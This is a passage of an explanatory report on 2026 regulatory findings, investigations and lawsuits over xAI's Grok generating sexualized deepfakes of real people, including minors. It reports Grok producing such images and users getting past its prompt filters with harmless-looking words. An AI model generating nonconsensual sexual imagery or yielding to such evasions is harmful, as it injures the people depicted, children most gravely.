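PIPEDA generally requires a company to have people's consent before it collects, uses or discloses their personal information. It also limits the company to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) concluded that both companies had violated these two requirements.

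The companies told the office that they had no process for asking the people in the pictures for consent, and didn't need one. They argued that the user who types the prompt is the one using the information, for "personal" and "artistic" purposes. X Safety had made a cruder version of this argument on 3 January. The office rejected the companies' argument because they take in the photograph, run the tool that alters it and do so as a business. It also held that a deepfake is the depicted person's own information, even though what it shows is false, and that material this sensitive requires express consent.

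On the second test, the office accepted that xAI and X have a legitimate interest in offering an image tool, but not in offering one that makes sexualized deepfakes of people without their consent. It reasoned that the companies could have put safeguards in place before launch and still offered much the same product at comparable cost.

The companies had to describe those safeguards to the office, which they had never done publicly. xAI said that before the surge it filtered prompts and outputs, partly by checking for words such as "child", and compared images with lists of known abuse material. Users got around the filters with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss". Both companies had also written privacy impact assessments, which are meant to identify risks before a product is released. X Corp.'s assessment covered an image model from December 2024. The company didn't add that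 model's successor, released in July 2025, until March 2026. xAI's assessment covered Grok in general but not the @grok account, which xAI regarded as another way to reach the same service. The office thought the account needed its own assessment, because anyone who can open a thread can see the pictures the account posts there. xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualized deepfakes a "low" risk.

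According to the findings, the companies said they launched the "Edit image" button on 23 and 24 December, so it was available before Grok made the picture of the two girls. Holyrood had dated the launch to 29 December. X Corp. said it started its crisis protocol on 28 December and began working with xAI the same day. If so, the apology note's claim that xAI was reviewing the matter happened to be true.

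xAI also said that it stopped @grok from answering prompts for sexualized deepfakes on 8 January, six days before X announced such a rule. That would help explain why AI Forensics found so few of these images on 13 and 14 January. It extended the block to the rest of Grok on 14 January, by its own account, but Reuters journalists were still getting such pictures from the chatbot weeks later.

The office thought that taking more than ten days to respond was too slow. X Corp. disagreed, writing in its updated assessment that the incident "evidences the effectiveness of this incident response protocol". It told the office that violations had fallen by about half by March, but the office pointed out that no one had given the baseline for that comparison. X Corp. had removed 126 posts after reports from users in Canada, and xAI said it could not reliably produce a similar count for its separate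 website and app.

Dufresne's main recommendation was that the companies suspend Grok Imagine, the image generator, on all their products until they could show that the safeguards worked. They refused, saying that their newer measures made a suspension unnecessary. They agreed to the other recommendations:

- a formal process, within six months, for anticipating privacy problems in new products
- a yearly audit by an independent outside firm until the problem is fully resolved
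- documents, also within six months, showing that they look for sexualized deepfakes regularly and not only after an incident
- a progress report within three months on user warnings and on better internal assessments

They also promised quarterly reports with statistics. The six-month deadlines fall around 11 December 2026.

The office classed the complaint as well-founded and unresolved. In its news release, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes* (2026), it acknowledged that it cannot give companies orders, and Dufresne asked Parliament for the power to issue orders and fines. He can ask the Federal Court to order compliance, but that is slower. So far the companies have promised to report on their safeguards and have kept the product running.

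### The open cases in Europe

Ofcom can impose much heavier penalties than the Canadian commissioner, but it has yet to reach even a provisional finding. It opened its case on 12 January against X Internet Unlimited Company, X's provider in Britain. It is investigating whether X met its duties under the Online Safety Act to properly assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering CSAM and intimate image abuse, and remove such material quickly. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to make internet providers block the site.

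On 3 February, Ofcom determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in the case, according to a timeline kept by the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). The companies told the Canadian office that xAI, not X Corp., operates the @grok account, so Ofcom is investigating the network that displayed the images but cannot investigate the company that made them. Later that month, Ofcom announced that its researchers would test X and Grok using accounts it controlled.

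The latest news is in Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026), updated on 14 October. Ofcom had discovered that some pornography on X was visible to accounts whose users had not proved they were adults. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the part of the case about protecting children from harmful content, without making a finding, to concentrate on illegal content. The age-check fault had little to do with Grok, and the case still covers CSAM and nonconsensual images. Ofcom hopes to publish another update by the end of the year.

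The European Commission announced its own case on 26 January under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The case was still undecided on 3 December. That day, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) summarized a forthcoming study of X's annual risk reports. None of the three reports X has published mentions Grok, and one rates the spread of CSAM on X a "low risk item".

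Vergnolle argues that X had to assess Grok, whether as part of X or as a closely related system, though X could argue that Grok belongs to another company and so has no place in a report on X. The companies' statements to Canada support Vergnolle's position at least in part. They described three versions of Grok and said that X Corp. itself provides the one built into X's pages, so it's hard to see how X could leave that version out. The @grok account is less clear, since xAI runs it and told the Canadian office that it resembles "any other user account" in many ways. But X's duties under the DSA also cover what users' accounts do on the network.

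France's case is criminal, so individuals as well as companies could be punished. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over alleged abuse of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data when French ministers reported Grok's images to them on 2 January. They widened the inquiry to cover sexual deepfakes and Holocaust denial. On 3 February they searched X's Paris offices with help from Europol, the EU's police agency, and summoned Musk and X's former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to a hearing on 20 April. Musk did not appear, and the prosecutors said his absence would not prevent them from continuing. In March, Le Monde reported that prosecutors suspected Musk of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value, though this was not a charge. Vergnolle cites the suspicion as part of the commercial background.

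Data-protection authorities have also opened inquiries. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office is investigating both X and xAI, which Ofcom can't examine. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened its inquiry in February. It is checking, among other things, whether X had a lawful basis for using people's data and whether it assessed the risks beforehand, much the same questions that the Canadian office examined. The British and Irish regulators can each fine a large company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. Irish police have pursued the people making the images, with 244 investigations by early March, about half of them concerning child abuse material.

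### Blocks in Asia and letters in America

Three Asian governments went further than Europe's regulators and blocked access to Grok: Indonesia on 10 January, Malaysia on 11 January and the Philippines on 16 January. All three restored access after the companies promised or announced new safeguards, the Philippines after five days and the others by 1 February.

These blocks probably put more pressure on xAI in January than the formal inquiries did, but protests were coming from so many places when the product changed that it is hard to credit any one of them. Governments had little time to check what they had been promised. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, and Grok was still complying with most of the Reuters test prompts later that month.

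In the United States, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation on 14 January into whether xAI had broken state law. On 23 January, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, calling on it to stop Grok from generating sexual deepfakes. The letter is not legally binding, but any of them could sue.

### What the lawsuits argue

Most of the people suing xAI argue that it built a defective product. The clearest version of this argument is Berger Montague's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the law firm filed in San José on 23 January for a woman in South Carolina. It lists precautions that other developers take, such as removing sexual images from the training data, hiring outsiders to attack the safeguards before release, screening prompts, and checking each picture before the user sees it. The lawyers allege that xAI skipped these steps or did them badly.

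The lawyers' strongest evidence is Grok's published system prompt, which tells the model that, unless told otherwise, "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content". They conclude that xAI expressly programmed Grok to make any adult content requested, including deepfakes. The quotation doesn't fully support that conclusion, because permission for adult content in general isn't an instruction to undress real people, and xAI's usage policy prohibited pornographic depictions of them. But according to the complaint, a separate safety prompt told Grok to avoid CSAM and included no similar rule for deepfakes of women.

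Cases involving children add claims that don't depend on product design. Three Tennessee plaintiffs, two of them minors, sued in the same court on 16 March. Claims Journal's *Tennessee Minors Sue Musk’s XAI, Alleging Grok Generated Sexual Images of Them* (2026) reports that they want to represent everyone in the United States who is recognizable in sexualized images made by Grok. Two more plaintiffs joined in July. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), an NPR story, lists the claims as producing CSAM, profiting from sex trafficking, negligence, defective design and public nuisance. The plaintiffs want money and better safeguards.

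One of the new plaintiffs, from Wyoming, alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images and videos from one photograph taken when she was about 11. According to the complaint, xAI sent a single report about her to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation, attached none of the images, and did not supply the stepfather's IP address despite repeated requests from officials. Her lawyers at Lieff Cabraser call this obstruction of a police investigation. A breach of the reporting law alone may be difficult to prove because, as the clearinghouse itself has complained, the law does not require companies to include usable details.

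The amended complaint also names Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. The original three plaintiffs now say the app on the perpetrator's phone relied on Stability's tools. xAI may well use that to argue that another company's model made the pictures of them.

Another class action, described in Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, accuses xAI of training Grok on its own abusive output. The city of Baltimore sued on 25 March under consumer-protection law. In London, Jess Asato, a Labour member of parliament who had criticized Musk and Grok, sued in the High Court in June for misuse of private information and breach of data-protection law. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, reported in July that Asato was also seeking an order requiring "effective and permanent technical measures" against sexualized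 images of her. This would be a stronger remedy than damages because it would require xAI to block such images, which Grok's promises to St. Clair did not do.

### How xAI has defended itself

xAI has so far fought the American cases mainly over where they should be heard. X's terms of service direct users to sue in the Northern District of Texas, which doesn't include X's headquarters. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told KQED that the choice was "a form of judge shopping".

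The tactic has worked against Ashley St. Clair. She sued in a New York state court on 15 January, and xAI moved the case to federal court and filed its own suit in Texas, alleging that she had broken the terms by suing in New York. Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026) reports that the New York judge denied her request for immediate relief within days. She calls the Texas suit "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's case summary, *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp* (2026). Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026), which doesn't name the plaintiff but is evidently about her, reports that by July the judge had decided to send her case to Texas and refused to delay the move while she petitioned an appeals court. Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*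 reports that xAI was still pursuing its suit against her in August.

xAI has had less success in San José, where the first class action now has four plaintiffs. It argued that the three who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices of new terms. Their lawyers replied that the company had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* reports that xAI also wanted the case paused during related criminal proceedings. The fourth plaintiff doesn't appear to use X, and her father has been arrested on charges involving child abuse material. In late September the judge refused to transfer or pause the case, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. He has also let the plaintiffs keep their names private, which xAI had opposed. In an unrelated privacy case in August, another San José judge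 found that Grok's own sign-up page was too unclear to bind a user to its terms, PPC Land reported.

None of these rulings decides whether xAI is liable. A bigger obstacle for the plaintiffs may be Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expected the Tennessee case to test the law's limits. Section 230 covers content that someone else provides, and a picture generated by xAI's own software fits that description poorly. The company's best reply would be the one it gave in Canada, that the user is the real author.

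In July xAI acted on that argument by suing a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to generate CSAM, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Techdirt (2026) objected in its headline, *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok's CSAM Problem, Sues a User*. xAI's claim against the user doesn't strictly conflict with the claims against xAI, since a user can be guilty of a crime and the company still negligent for making it easy.

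### Grok's words as evidence

Grok's apology has played almost no part in these proceedings. The Canadian office mentions the apology once, in a timeline, and dates it to 28 December, although the number in the post's URL indicates that it was posted at the turn of the year. The office based its conclusions on the companies' written answers and public data. Ofcom does not mention the apology on its case page.

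Berger Montague's lawyers leave Grok's apology out of their account of how xAI reacted, though they had a good opportunity to use it. They allege instead that the company's response "was not to admit that it had made a mistake". Leaving it out is probably the better strategy, because a company that never apologized looks worse to a jury than one that did, and a plaintiff who quoted the apology would invite xAI to quote the defiant reply.

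St. Clair has more reason to rely on Grok's words, but its replies to her would be useful mainly as a record of what the product did after she objected, which doesn't require treating them as a confession by xAI.

### New laws, and laws already on their way

Several rules that people now associate with Grok predate the scandal. The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain also passed a law in 2025 making it an offence to create such images with AI. On 12 January the government said it would bring that offence into force within the week, so the scandal affected the law's timing more than its content.

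In spring 2026, Canadian members of Parliament amended a criminal-law bill they were already considering so that it would cover AI-made and "nearly nude" images. They voted down a further amendment to cover images of people in transparent swimwear or with blood or bruises, both of which users had requested from Grok. On 10 June, the day before Dufresne's announcement, the Canadian government introduced a separate bill on the safety of social media and chatbots. In the United States, Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis Discussing xAI Grok Child Safety* (2026) mentions Minnesota's new law against "nudify" apps alongside the firm's case.

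The EU's ban on AI "nudification" tools is the rule most closely tied to the events of January. After the Grok images appeared, lawmakers added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package of AI Act amendments that the European Commission had proposed in November 2025, largely to simplify and postpone other duties. The ban also covers AI-generated CSAM and has applied since 2 December 2026, as the Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

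Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the DSA against X. The ban has the advantage of applying to AI tools directly, whereas the DSA applies to the platforms that carry their output. But the ban took effect eleven months after the surge and can't be applied retroactively, so the Commission still has to win its DSA case over the images Grok generated then.
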